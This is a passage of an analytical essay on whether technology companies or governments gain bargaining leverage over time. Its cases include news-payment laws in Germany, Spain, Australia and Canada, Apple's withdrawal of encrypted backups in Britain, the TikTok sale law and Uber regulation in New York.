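Local staff can make a company vulnerable too. In August 2024 the social network X closed its office in Brazil, saying that a Supreme Court judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The court then blocked the service. Closing the office protected the staff, but X evidently still wanted its Brazilian users. It later appointed a new representative and paid its fines, and the court restored access in October.

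Regulators also learn, acquiring documents, specialist staff and experience of earlier cases, much as local engineers learned to run mines. Evidence of harm takes time to accumulate as well. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court, which had found Meta to blame for harming children's wellbeing, ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and change how its services work for young users. A court could hardly have had the evidence for that finding when Facebook was new.

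This knowledge can go out of date, because a software company can redesign its product every week while a copper mine changes slowly. A regulator that has spent five years investigating a feed may find that the company has replaced it. Experience therefore helps regulators most with things that change less, such as how a company makes money, what data it keeps and how it has behaved.

### Has public support for regulation grown?

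If governments gain with time, public support for regulation might be expected to rise as products age. The polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked American adults five times whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does now, less, or about the same. Pew Research Center (2024) published these results:

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
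| More than now | 51% | 47% | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Less than now | 9% | 11% | 9% | 20% | 16% |

Support for more regulation was the same in 2024 as in 2018, while support for less regulation had grown. Party politics seems to explain more of the change in opinion than the age of the products does. Liberal Democrats' support for more regulation rose from 52% to 70% between June 2020 and April 2021, when the products were only ten months older, according to Pew Research Center's *56% of Americans support more regulation of major technology companies* (2021). Anderson found in *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024) that 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans wanted more regulation, although the two parties had been almost level in 2020.

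Opinion has moved further on some specific questions. The share of Americans who wanted the government to restrict false information online rose from 39% in 2018 to 55% by 2023, then fell to 51%, according to MediaPost's *Support For Online Content Restrictions Slips Among Americans, Pew Finds* (2025). The preference for self-regulation that Culpepper and Thelen saw in the 2018 figure has therefore weakened, but support for government action has not risen steadily.

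Recent polls on social media regulation have produced conflicting results. Lange and Rozen report that 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted firmer oversight of social media companies, even though 70% said their time on the platforms was fun. But Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* (2026) found that Americans wanted the government to stay out of regulating social media. It appeared just after the government had forced a change in TikTok's ownership, so its respondents may have had that kind of intervention in mind, whereas the Reuters/Ipsos poll appeared amid lawsuits over harm to children.

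Americans have wanted more regulation of AI from much earlier in its life as a consumer product. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more, up six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but a majority of Republicans agreed. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026), a survey of 2,980 people, found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The figure was only slightly lower, at 73%, among people who used AI every day.

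These levels are not directly comparable with Pew's, because the pollsters asked different questions. They do suggest that people can want rules on a technology while it is still new. But people who want rules may not trust the government to write them. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 67% of adults did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust the companies. A company can exploit distrust of the government when it opposes a particular bill.

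### Leverage follows alternatives

If support for regulation does not rise reliably as a technology ages, and miners and car makers fared so differently, time itself may not favour either side. Emerson's theory supports this view because it traces power only to how much each side wants what the other controls and how easily it can get that elsewhere. A technology's age would therefore matter only if it changed one of those things.

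A third party can also shift the balance. Emerson imagined two children who take turns because they have only each other to play with. When a third child moves in and befriends one of them, the befriended child gradually comes to dominate the other, who has done nothing differently. In the same way, a company that finds a large new market abroad can drive a harder bargain at home, even if use of its product at home has not grown.

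Emerson expected the weaker side to respond, because a large imbalance encourages the stronger side to use its power. Sometimes the weaker side merely gets used to the demands. He called this cost reduction and warned that it leaves the imbalance in place. If a government rewrites its privacy law to suit a supplier and then persuades itself that the new law is better, it will have less to argue about but will be just as exposed to the supplier's next demand.

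Emerson's four ways of correcting the imbalance itself all have counterparts in regulation:

- The weaker side can want the product less. In 2023 the European Commission told its staff to remove TikTok from their work phones. This reduced the institution's own use of the app, although ordinary Europeans relied on it as much as before.
- It can develop alternatives. European law gives people a right to take their personal data to another service, and European governments have tried to replace American cloud suppliers.
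- It can give the stronger side more reason to stay. Ireland attracted American technology companies with low taxes and defended their interests in EU negotiations. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes research showing that the companies came to depend on the Irish government as a result. But every Irish government also had to consider what the companies wanted.
- It can form a coalition. EU countries adopt many technology rules together, so a company that objects must consider losing the whole European market. International tax reform shows how this can fail. When talks at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, stalled, governments introduced their own separate taxes on digital services.

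Emerson reported two experiments that supported parts of his theory. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about belonging to it, and less when other groups accepted them. But these were small groups, and a ministry negotiating with Google also faces lawyers, voters and allied governments. Emerson offered no single measure of dependence. His theory therefore helps identify where leverage comes from, but it does not predict how quickly a country can build an alternative or how much that will cost.

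### Leverage follows public attention

Public attention can change the balance of bargaining power even when the alternatives stay the same. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) examined corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter greatly to managers but which most voters ignore. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, business leaders generally got the rules they wanted, and the rules differed between countries mainly because their business leaders wanted different things.

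Culpepper calls this quiet politics. When few people are watching, legislators defer to managers because of their expertise and lobbying, which he thinks matter more than campaign donations. When many voters care about an issue, such as executive pay, politicians have a reason to listen to others. Groups with less money can then win, particularly if they get news coverage.

Culpepper's later article describes several cases that test this idea. Swiss business groups united against ballot proposals on immigration and executive pay and lost both votes. But they defeated a proposed inheritance tax by persuading the public that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. Public attention gives the opponents of business a chance to win but doesn't guarantee it. In Britain, once it was clear that the government would impose structural reforms after the financial crisis, each large bank focused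 on protecting itself, which made it easier for the government to play them off against each other.

Public attention to a product does not rise or fall steadily as the product ages. A new app may attract great interest because it is new, then become so ordinary that only specialists follow the rules on how it shares data. A scandal can quickly bring public attention back. In Pew's 2021 survey, 69% of people who had heard at least a fair amount about the debate on regulating technology companies wanted more regulation, compared with 42% of those who had heard little or nothing. This fits Culpepper's argument, but people who already wanted regulation may have been more likely to follow the debate.

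Culpepper helped develop the ideas of both quiet politics and platform power. The two are compatible if public attention can help a company whose users see a rule as a threat and hurt a company whose users are angry with it. In that case, how people understand a rule matters as much as how many of them notice it.

Culpepper also doubts that attention works as well as it once did, because it can discipline a government only when people get roughly the same news. When they follow different sources and distrust each other's, a scandal may alarm one party's voters and leave the others indifferent, as the partisan shifts in Pew's polls suggest.

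### Do states build substitutes for AI companies?

Some scholars of international relations argue that governments are already responding to their dependence on AI companies, mostly in ways that fit Emerson's theory. In their view, the companies' power comes much more from controlling things others need to build and use AI than from lobbying or providing jobs. Nvidia, for example, has supplied about nine in ten of the specialised processors that data centres use, and a few American companies run most of the large cloud services.

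International trade rules, which governments designed mainly to restrain each other, do little to restrain such companies. States have therefore turned to export controls, bans on foreign platforms and rules on where companies may store data. They have also formed small groups of allied governments and companies, because chips, energy, money and skilled people are spread too widely for most countries to assemble them alone. On this argument, the digital economy is splitting into rival blocs as a result.

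The blocs work differently from country to country. The United Arab Emirates has offered cheap energy and finance, and agreed to adopt American security standards, in return for advanced chips. China supplies cloud services and surveillance equipment to partner countries. Germany has planned a public-sector AI service that uses OpenAI's models but runs on the cloud of the German company SAP.

These arrangements may not reduce dependence much. Germany gains more control over where its data is stored, but would still need to replace OpenAI's models if the company withdrew them. The Emirates has obtained chips by accepting conditions from Washington, so it may have exchanged some dependence on companies for dependence on another state. Governments that treat AI companies as strategic partners also give them a say in the rules. The argument is persuasive about governments' aims, but the evidence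 so far is mostly agreements and investment plans. A better test would be whether a country could now refuse supplier terms it would previously have accepted.

### Where the three views disagree

Four questions separate the three views:

| Question | If companies gain with time | If governments gain with time | If leverage follows alternatives and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies carry out threats to withdraw, and do the threats work? | Governments give way more readily as more people rely on the service | Threats become bluffs as the company earns more in the country | Threats work where users lack a good substitute, whatever the product's age |
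| Do users take the company's side? | More do so as the service becomes part of daily life | Fewer do so as evidence of harm accumulates | It depends on whether they think a rule threatens the service |
| Does business reliance block remedies? | Courts and regulators choose weaker remedies as more firms build on the product | Experience helps regulators design remedies that firms can live with | Remedies are hard only where firms cannot switch |
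| Do companies' own positions harden? | Yes, because they have more to protect and more power to protect it | No, because they accept rules in order to keep their revenue | Positions change with competition and public anger |

Withdrawals are easier to count than successful threats to withdraw. A company whose threat persuades a government to drop a bill has no need to leave, so a list of companies that left will include many whose threats failed. The most informative cases are those where one company faced similar rules in several countries that relied on it to different degrees.

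Users' behaviour is better evidence than their answers to polls, though it can mislead too. A company can generate thousands of complaints with one button, and those complaints are a poor guide to how users will vote.

When firms rely on a product, they and the company that sells it may warn that a remedy would be too disruptive. They may be right, but they also have a reason to exaggerate, so their predictions are worth comparing with what happened after a court or regulator went ahead.

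A company's general statements about regulation are a poor guide to whether its position has hardened, because it can call for regulation in principle while opposing every bill that would cost it money. It is more revealing to compare what the company said about the same kind of rule when it was small and when it was large, provided the rule would have cost it about the same share of revenue both times.

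## Do threats to withdraw a service work? News on Facebook and Google

Several countries have tried to make Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pay publishers for news. Publishers say that news helps the platforms sell advertising, while the platforms say that their links send publishers free readers. Because the laws are similar and the companies are the same, these disputes are unusually useful for comparing the effects of withdrawal threats. In most of them, the company threatened to remove only news, not its whole service.

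### Germany and Spain

In 2013 Germany gave publishers the right to charge search engines for showing more than a few words of an article. Google said it would not pay. A group of publishers, through a rights agency called VG Media, demanded a share of Google's revenue. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show only headlines for those publishers, without extracts or pictures, unless they let it use the material free. Most agreed. Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, refused for four of its websites but gave in after about two weeks. It said that visits from Google's search engine had fallen by 40% and visits from Google News, a page that collects headlines, by 80%.

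Google won because the German law allowed each publisher to waive payment. A publisher that refused on its own lost readers to rivals with fuller listings, even if publishers as a group would have done better by all refusing.

Spain's 2014 law removed this weakness by giving publishers a right to payment that they could not waive. Google responded by closing Google News in Spain that December but kept its search engine running. Google News carried no advertising, so the closure cost the company very little. The newspaper association that had lobbied for the law then asked the government to stop the closure.

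In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers bore nearly all of this loss, and large ones saw no significant change. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil estimated that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%.

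Calzada and Gil also studied Germany, where visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by about 8%. The company reported a much larger drop because it counted only readers who came through Google, and many people reached the sites in other ways. Axel Springer also had a reason to publicise the most alarming numbers, since it was campaigning against Google's dominance at the time.

Google News stayed out of Spain for the seven years that Spain kept its law. It returned in 2022, after Spain adopted new European copyright rules that let publishers negotiate individually.

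France stopped Google from using the German tactic. In 2019 Google asked French publishers for permission to show extracts of their articles for free. Most agreed, but they also complained to the competition authority. In 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith and forbade it to change how it displayed their articles during the talks. Google signed agreements with publishers, and the authority later fined it €500 million for failing to negotiate in good faith. The order worked because the authority treated the partial withdrawal itself as a likely abuse of a dominant position, so a less dominant company would have been free to drop the extracts.

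### Australia in 2021

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code required any platform the government named to negotiate with news businesses. If they could not agree, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. In January 2021 the head of Google Australia told a Senate committee that the company would withdraw its search engine from the country if the draft became law unchanged.

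Google's threat to withdraw search entirely was hard to believe because the company was earning more than A$4 billion a year from advertising in Australia, many times what publishers could hope to win. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied, "We don't respond to threats." Google may have been less concerned about Australia than about other governments copying the code, which would have made leaving somewhat more plausible.

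Microsoft then weakened Google's threat further by publicly supporting the code and offering to expand its search engine, Bing, and accept the same rules. Bing had less than 5% of Australian searches, and nobody knew how many people would have been happy with it, though the later experiment that paid Google users to try Bing suggests that many would have been. The offer still reduced what ministers expected the country to lose if Google left, and it cost Microsoft almost nothing. Within weeks Google was signing deals with the largest publishers, including Rupert Murdoch's News Corp.

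Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, blocking news for Australian users. It also took down pages belonging to health departments, fire services and charities during the pandemic. Facebook called the removals a mistake. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that, according to a whistleblower, the company had obstructed government links as a negotiating tactic (openparliament.ca).

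The government and Facebook reached a compromise within a week. Before naming a platform, the treasurer would have to consider its existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice. Mediation would have to come before arbitration. Parliament passed the amended code on 25 February, and Facebook restored news.

Both sides could claim success. Rod Sims, who then ran the competition regulator, estimated that publishers received deals worth more than A$200 million a year. The companies avoided the code because no treasurer ever named a platform under it. The deals therefore depended on the companies preferring them to the risk of being named. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. The government could have named Meta, but Meta could then have blocked news again and owed nothing. It had already shown in Canada that it was willing to do so.

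### Canada since 2023

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, followed the Australian model. It required Google and Meta to bargain with publishers and provided for arbitration if talks failed. Both companies said they would remove news instead. The Week's *Meta's Canadian news blockade is about more than just money* reported that Meta had done so completely by 9 August and that Google said it would follow.

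Google settled in November, shortly before the Act took effect. It agreed to pay C$100 million a year into a fund for news organisations, and in return the government exempted it from bargaining with each of them. Officials had estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year under their draft rules, so its threat, which it never carried out, probably saved it a good deal of money.

Meta's block seriously hurt publishers. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked the Facebook pages of Canadian news outlets from June to December 2023. Reactions, comments and shares fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones, and almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook. A follow-up, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024), found that 212 of the 713 local outlets previously active on social media were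 no longer posting on any of the five main platforms a year later. Outlets gained some attention on TikTok but lost 43% of their engagement across the five platforms.

Some small publishers had relied on Facebook for almost all their online readers. The River Valley Sun, a local paper with about 6,000 copies and almost 19,000 followers, had no website and published its articles on Facebook. Its online traffic disappeared overnight when Meta blocked news, according to the Reuters Institute's *In Canada's battle with Big Tech, smaller publishers are caught*. The Peak's *Meta's news block is hurting small outlets* reported that traffic to Village Media's two dozen local sites had fallen by a fifth.

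Larger outlets had mixed results. Heer (2024), in *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, cites estimates that website visits in the year to June 2024 fell by 27.8% for the Toronto Star and 6.7% for the public broadcaster CBC, but rose by 12.3% for City News.

The block cannot explain all of these losses. The researchers compared outlets before and after it without a control group, and Facebook was already showing people less news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents this decline. Facebook referrals to a sample of popular Canadian news sites were already about 35% lower in July 2023 than a year earlier. Canada's heritage ministry, which was responsible for the Act, also partly funds the observatory. But many local outlets abandoned their pages within weeks of the block, which a gradual decline would not explain.

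Meta lost little engagement when it blocked news in Canada. Daily users and time spent on Facebook there stayed roughly the same in the first weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Canada's News Block on Meta Has Minimal Impact on User Engagement* (2023). Meta said that links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds. Parker and colleagues examined more than 1.5 million posts in 589 political and local community Facebook groups that had often shared news links, and found no change in how much people posted or reacted. In a smaller sample of 60 groups, the number of people posting did not change either.

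One reason is that people got around the block. Some posted slightly altered web addresses and told others how to repair them, but screenshots seem to have been more common. In the political groups studied, screenshots of Canadian articles tripled in four months and attracted as much engagement as links once had. Meta therefore kept the discussion that news provoked, even though publishers lost visits to their sites.

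In a July 2024 survey of 1,463 Canadian adults, only 22% knew about the block, and 70% of Facebook users said they still used it for news. Platforms' power depends on users' anger, and Canadian users weren't angry enough to make the government repeal the Act or make Meta restore news. Publishers bore the loss and mostly blamed Meta, and neither the government nor Meta changed its position for more than two years.

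### Why some threats worked

The model in the first section suggests comparing what the company would lose by carrying out each threat with what it would have to pay.

| Dispute | What the company threatened to remove | Cost to the company of removing it | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014 | Extracts from publishers who wanted payment | Almost none | Publishers |
| Spain, 2014 | Google News | Almost none | Spain, seven years later |
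| Australia, 2021 (Google) | Its whole search engine | Over A$4 billion a year in revenue | Google, by signing deals |
| Australia, 2021 (Facebook) | News | Little revenue, but bad publicity | Both |
| Canada, 2023 (Google) | News links in search | A less useful search engine | Both |
| Canada, 2023 (Meta) | News | None that researchers could detect | Neither until at least 2026 |

Companies carried out the threats that would do them little harm and abandoned the one that would have done more. Google could drop Google News in Spain without losing much, and Meta could replace news in Facebook feeds with videos and posts from friends. But people who search for a current event expect to find articles about it, and some would have tried another search engine if Google had stopped linking to news.

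The countries' dependence on Facebook or Google as a whole explains much less. In 2024, 86% of Canadians used Facebook or Instagram every month, but Meta never threatened to take either away. Its leverage came from being able to remove news, which publishers needed on its platforms and Meta did not. That leverage had grown since 2021 because Facebook showed people less news, not because people used it more.

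The evidence also partly supports Meta's argument that publishers benefit from its links. If news were worth more to Facebook than Facebook's traffic is worth to publishers, the block should have hurt Meta more than it hurt publishers. Supporters of the laws can answer that the same evidence shows how unequal the bargaining is, since a publisher may accept free distribution only because it cannot do without the exposure. A block cannot show what a fair price would be.

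The table leaves out bills that may have failed to pass because of a threat. GZERO Media's *Meta's news ban in Canada has led to a media disaster* reports that Meta also warned it would remove news in California. In August 2024 California's legislators dropped their bill in favour of a fund worth nearly $250 million over five years, to which Google and the state would contribute. Google had also lobbied hard against the bill and tested removing links to Californian news sites, so Meta's threat was not the only pressure on legislators.

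### How Australia's levy removes the gain from blocking news

Australia took a different approach after Meta let its deals lapse. On 20 August 2026, Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on a platform's local advertising revenue that applies whether or not the platform carries news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*).

The draft bill published in April set the rate at 2.25% of all Australian revenue, and in early August ministers changed this to 2.5% of digital advertising revenue. Most news reports gave 2.5% when the bill passed, but the opposition senator Sarah Henderson told Parliament that the final rate was 2.75%, and the law firm JWS also gives 2.75% in *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026).

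The charge applies to groups with more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue that run a social network with over 5 million monthly users or a search engine with over 10 million. Each dollar they pay a large publisher takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar they pay a small or medium-sized one takes off A$2. A platform must reach deals with at least eight news groups, and no single deal can cover more than a quarter of its charge. The government passes whatever it collects to news businesses, largely according to how many journalists they employ.

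Suppose a platform earns A$4 billion a year from Australian advertising and would lose A$5 million a year by blocking news. Its charge, at 2.75% of that revenue, is A$110 million, which it can cancel by paying large publishers A$73 million. The table below shows costs in millions of Australian dollars. The revenue, the cost of blocking and the profit lost by leaving are invented, and the 2021 column assumes deals of the same size.

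| What the platform does | Cost under the 2021 code | Cost under the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Carries news and pays publishers | 73 | 73 |
| Blocks news and makes no deals | 5 | 115 |
| Blocks news but still pays publishers | 78 | 78 |
| Leaves Australia | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Blocking news saved this platform 68 under the old code, but it saves nothing under the levy, because the platform owes the charge either way and also loses the 5 if it blocks. The platform can escape the levy only by leaving Australia, which costs far more than paying. In the terms of the first section, the government replaced a rule on one function, which the company could switch off, with a rule on the whole business, which it could not afford to abandon.

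The charge also protects Australia's bargaining position. When Meta blocked news in Canada, publishers lost their audience on Facebook and got no money from Meta. If it did the same in Australia, publishers would lose the audience but share the proceeds of the charge. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, was asked at the Australian Government's *Press conference* in August what would happen if platforms walked away, and he said they would pay more. He estimated that the charge would raise A$350 million to A$400 million a year if platforms made no deals, while publishers would receive A$200 million to A$250 million if platforms made deals. Those figures assumed a rate of 2.5%, and at 2.75% the charge would raise about a tenth more.

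Deals also have a tax advantage for the companies. The Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive* explains that platforms cannot deduct the charge when they calculate their corporate income tax. They can usually deduct ordinary business payments to publishers.

The levy does not stop a company from blocking news to discourage other governments. In the example, blocking news would cost only 5 more than the platform was already paying, which a company might accept. The law may also become outdated quickly because it excludes search services that rely mainly on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. Advertising revenue that moves to those services could fall outside the law.

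Meta's main objection is that the charge has nothing to do with news. According to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026), the company called the draft "broader than digital services taxes". It has a point, because a charge that a platform could avoid by dropping news would fail as the 2021 code did. Separating the charge from news makes it hard to escape, but also makes it look like a tax on American companies, which gave those companies an argument to take to Washington.

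### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain's Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give the authorities access to customers' cloud data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups, photos and other files so that not even Apple can read them. Two weeks after the reports, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the order at a tribunal.

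The Home Office had little reason to regret losing the setting. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most British backups and can hand them over when it receives a warrant, which gave the authorities much of what they wanted in Britain. The withdrawal hurt users who cared about privacy, but they were probably a small minority, since the setting was optional and had been available in Britain for only about two years.

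Apple's withdrawal did not satisfy the whole order, because the order reportedly covered users in other countries too. The American government objected to that. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access that would have affected Americans. In October newspapers reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable in Britain then.

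American pressure therefore changed the rule for Americans, while Apple's withdrawal did not get the rule lifted for its British customers.

### How much of the leverage belongs to the home government

Most of the companies in these disputes are American, and the United States has increasingly bargained on their behalf. This makes it hard to tell whether a government gave way because it feared losing a service or because it feared tariffs.

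Canada's digital services tax is the best case for separating the effect of withdrawal threats from that of US trade pressure, because no company had to withdraw anything. The tax was 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users above a threshold, backdated to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Google added a surcharge to advertisements shown in Canada but kept serving the country. The Biden administration formally objected in 2024, but Canada went ahead. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would scrap it.

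The news dispute moved more slowly. Meta's block on news did not change the Canadian government's position in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026 the United States had named the Online News Act as an obstacle to trade, according to Global News' *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news after ban*. The Canadian government was open to a deal with Meta, but it told Osman and Patriquin (2026), reporters at The Logic, that it had "no intention" of changing the Act.

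In November 2026 Politico reported, citing an unnamed official, that Meta and the Canadian government had been close to a deal that summer. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) gives the terms. Meta would stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes Google's money. In exchange, the government would exempt Meta from the Act. The proposal was part of wider trade negotiations, which Canada ended in August after accusing the White House of making last-minute demands that threatened Canadian sovereignty.

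These terms would have been far better than Google's. Google pays C$100 million a year under an agreement that expires in 2029, whereas Meta would have had no fixed sum to pay. The media policy writer Howard Law (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, points out that Meta was likely to seek deals anyway, to supply its AI products with news, and could choose which publishers to pay. If the government accepted such terms, Google would have a strong reason to ask for the same in 2029. Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, made a similar point in *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter urging the minister to reject any deal that brought in less than Google's payment.

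The evidence for the near-deal is thin. It comes from one anonymous source, the minister would not discuss the matter, and the head of a publishers' association told Law he was confident it was only a rumour. But Meta's own statements are consistent with the report. Its Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, said in November that the dispute would "very likely" be settled through the trade talks. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) interprets her remark as a pressure tactic.

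If the report is right, trade pressure achieved more in a few months than the block had in two years. But the block still mattered because it gave Meta something to offer. A government that exempts a company needs to show voters a benefit, and the return of news to Facebook would have been one. Google never removed its links, so it has no similar benefit to offer.

Australia faced the same pressure and passed its levy anyway. The White House called the plan "foreign extortion" (Gray, 2026, *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice*). Meta argued that it broke Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and could provoke a response from Washington (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). In June the government delayed the bill until after Parliament's winter break, saying it needed to work through consultation responses.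 When the bill came back, it applied only to advertising revenue, a narrower base, but at a higher rate that kept the expected total the same.

In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, American trade officials had also asked Australia to suspend its original news code, but Australia passed it anyway. After the levy passed, a group linked to the Republican Party asked the administration to open a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to tariffs. The request came up in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), the day after the vote.

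Canada's greater reliance on exports to the United States may explain much of the difference. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports there and Australia about a twentieth, so losing access to the American market would be disastrous for Canada but manageable for Australia. Australians rely on Facebook and Google much as Canadians do, so dependence on the products cannot account for the different outcomes. Support from the main opposition party and nearly all the large publishers probably also helped Australia's government.

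This is dependence in Emerson's sense, but on a country's market instead of a company's product. A company can use it as leverage only by persuading its home government to act, which takes lobbying and a sympathetic president. The companies' instrumental power in Washington thus gives them bargaining power in Ottawa. An election can create or remove that bargaining power, however widely people abroad use the product.

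A company's home government also has its own aims. Canada's news law was one of many items in the trade talks, and when the talks collapsed over other demands, so did Meta's exemption.

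## Do users defend the products they rely on? TikTok, Uber and age limits on social media

Few Canadians objected when Meta removed news from Facebook, but they could still use the rest of the service. Users have more reason to defend a company when a government threatens the whole service, as the United States did with TikTok, or shuts out a large group of people, as Australia did when it barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social networks.

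### TikTok in the United States

In April 2024 Congress passed a law giving ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it did not, app stores and web hosts would have to drop TikTok. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, about half the population.

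TikTok tried to get its users to lobby against the bill. On 7 March 2024, as a House committee prepared to vote, the app showed many users a full-screen warning of a shutdown, asked for their zip code and offered a button that called their representative. Some offices received so many calls, including some from schoolchildren, that staff switched off the phones. The committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to 0, and the House passed it six days later by 352 to 65. Supporters of the bill said the calls proved their point by showing that a foreign-owned app could mobilise Americans on demand.

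The Pew Research Center asked American adults four times whether they would support a government ban on TikTok:

| | March 2023 | Autumn 2023 | Summer 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 50% | 38% | 32% | 34% |
| Oppose | 22% | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| Not sure | 28% | 35% | 39% | 33% |

TikTok users were much less likely than non-users to support a ban (19% compared with 60% in the first poll), but the fall in support may not show users rallying to the app. Most of the fall came in 2023, before the bill existed, and Pew found that about a third of adults used TikTok in both 2023 and 2024. The first poll also came weeks after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, so some of the early support may have reflected alarm about China that later faded.

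The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down the next evening and came back about 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay the deadline. He then signed five orders in 2025 telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The law allowed only one extension, of 90 days, and only if a sale was already well under way, but Congress did little about the orders.

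Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020. By 2025 he had millions of followers on the app and credited it with helping him win young voters, which is close to what the theory of platform power would predict. He also had other reasons to delay a ban. Jeff Yass, a large Republican donor, had a stake in ByteDance through his trading firm, and the delays gave Trump something to bargain with in trade talks with China, which had to approve any transfer of TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

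The sale closed on 22 January 2026. A new company with a mostly American board now runs the app in the United States. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15% of the new company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which an app legally counts as foreign-controlled. ByteDance's own businesses also kept advertising and online shopping. The new company stores American data on Oracle's servers and retrains the algorithm on that data under a licence from ByteDance. Critics doubt that the licence complies with the law, which forbids the two companies from cooperating to run the algorithm.

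Users' reliance on TikTok therefore did not stop the law from passing, but it probably helped to delay its enforcement and soften its terms. ByteDance still lost control of the app. TikTok had argued in court that a sale was impossible, but ByteDance accepted one rather than give up American revenue that had reportedly reached $16 billion in 2023.

### Uber in New York

New York allows a rare comparison because the same mayor tried to restrict Uber twice. In 2015 Bill de Blasio proposed to limit the growth of large ride-hailing fleets to about 1% for a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders waits of 25 minutes or no cars at all, and urged them to write to the city. It also spent more than $3 million on advertising and argued in some of the ads that yellow taxis neglected Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. The state's governor sided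 with Uber, and the city dropped the plan in July.

In August 2018 the city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. It also ordered minimum pay for drivers. Uber had far more riders by then and again asked them to object. If Uber's leverage simply grew with use, the city's second attempt should have been harder than its first.

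Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, attributes both outcomes to the breadth of the coalitions on each side. He used discourse network analysis, which records who makes which claims in a public debate and links people and groups that make the same ones. This shows how alliances shift as the argument changes. He found that the success of regulation depended on whether its supporters could assemble a broad coalition, and that the stories people told about Uber affected who joined.

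In 2015 the argument was about traffic, and Uber could answer that the mayor was protecting taxi owners at the expense of riders whom taxis refused to pick up. By 2018 it was mostly about drivers. At least six taxi and hire-car drivers had killed themselves in less than a year, one of them outside City Hall after publishing a long message that blamed the city's politicians. A taxi licence that had sold for more than $1 million in 2014 was worth a fraction of that. A study for the city by the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich found that 85% of app drivers earned less than the proposed minimum of $17.22 an hour after expenses.

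Drivers who already worked for the apps also had a reason to want a cap, because every new car took some of their fares. Uber could no longer claim to be defending its drivers against the taxi industry. A year of scandals had also damaged its reputation and forced out its founder, Travis Kalanick, as chief executive.

The 2018 rule also affected riders much less than a cap in 2015 would have. The city had more than 100,000 hire cars by then, up from about 63,000 in 2015, and the council let all of them keep working. The service already reached nearly every part of the city, whereas in 2015 it was still spreading. Riders lost only the extra cars that would have come later, which they were unlikely to miss. A government that waits may therefore find it easier to limit a product's growth, though the limit then achieves less.

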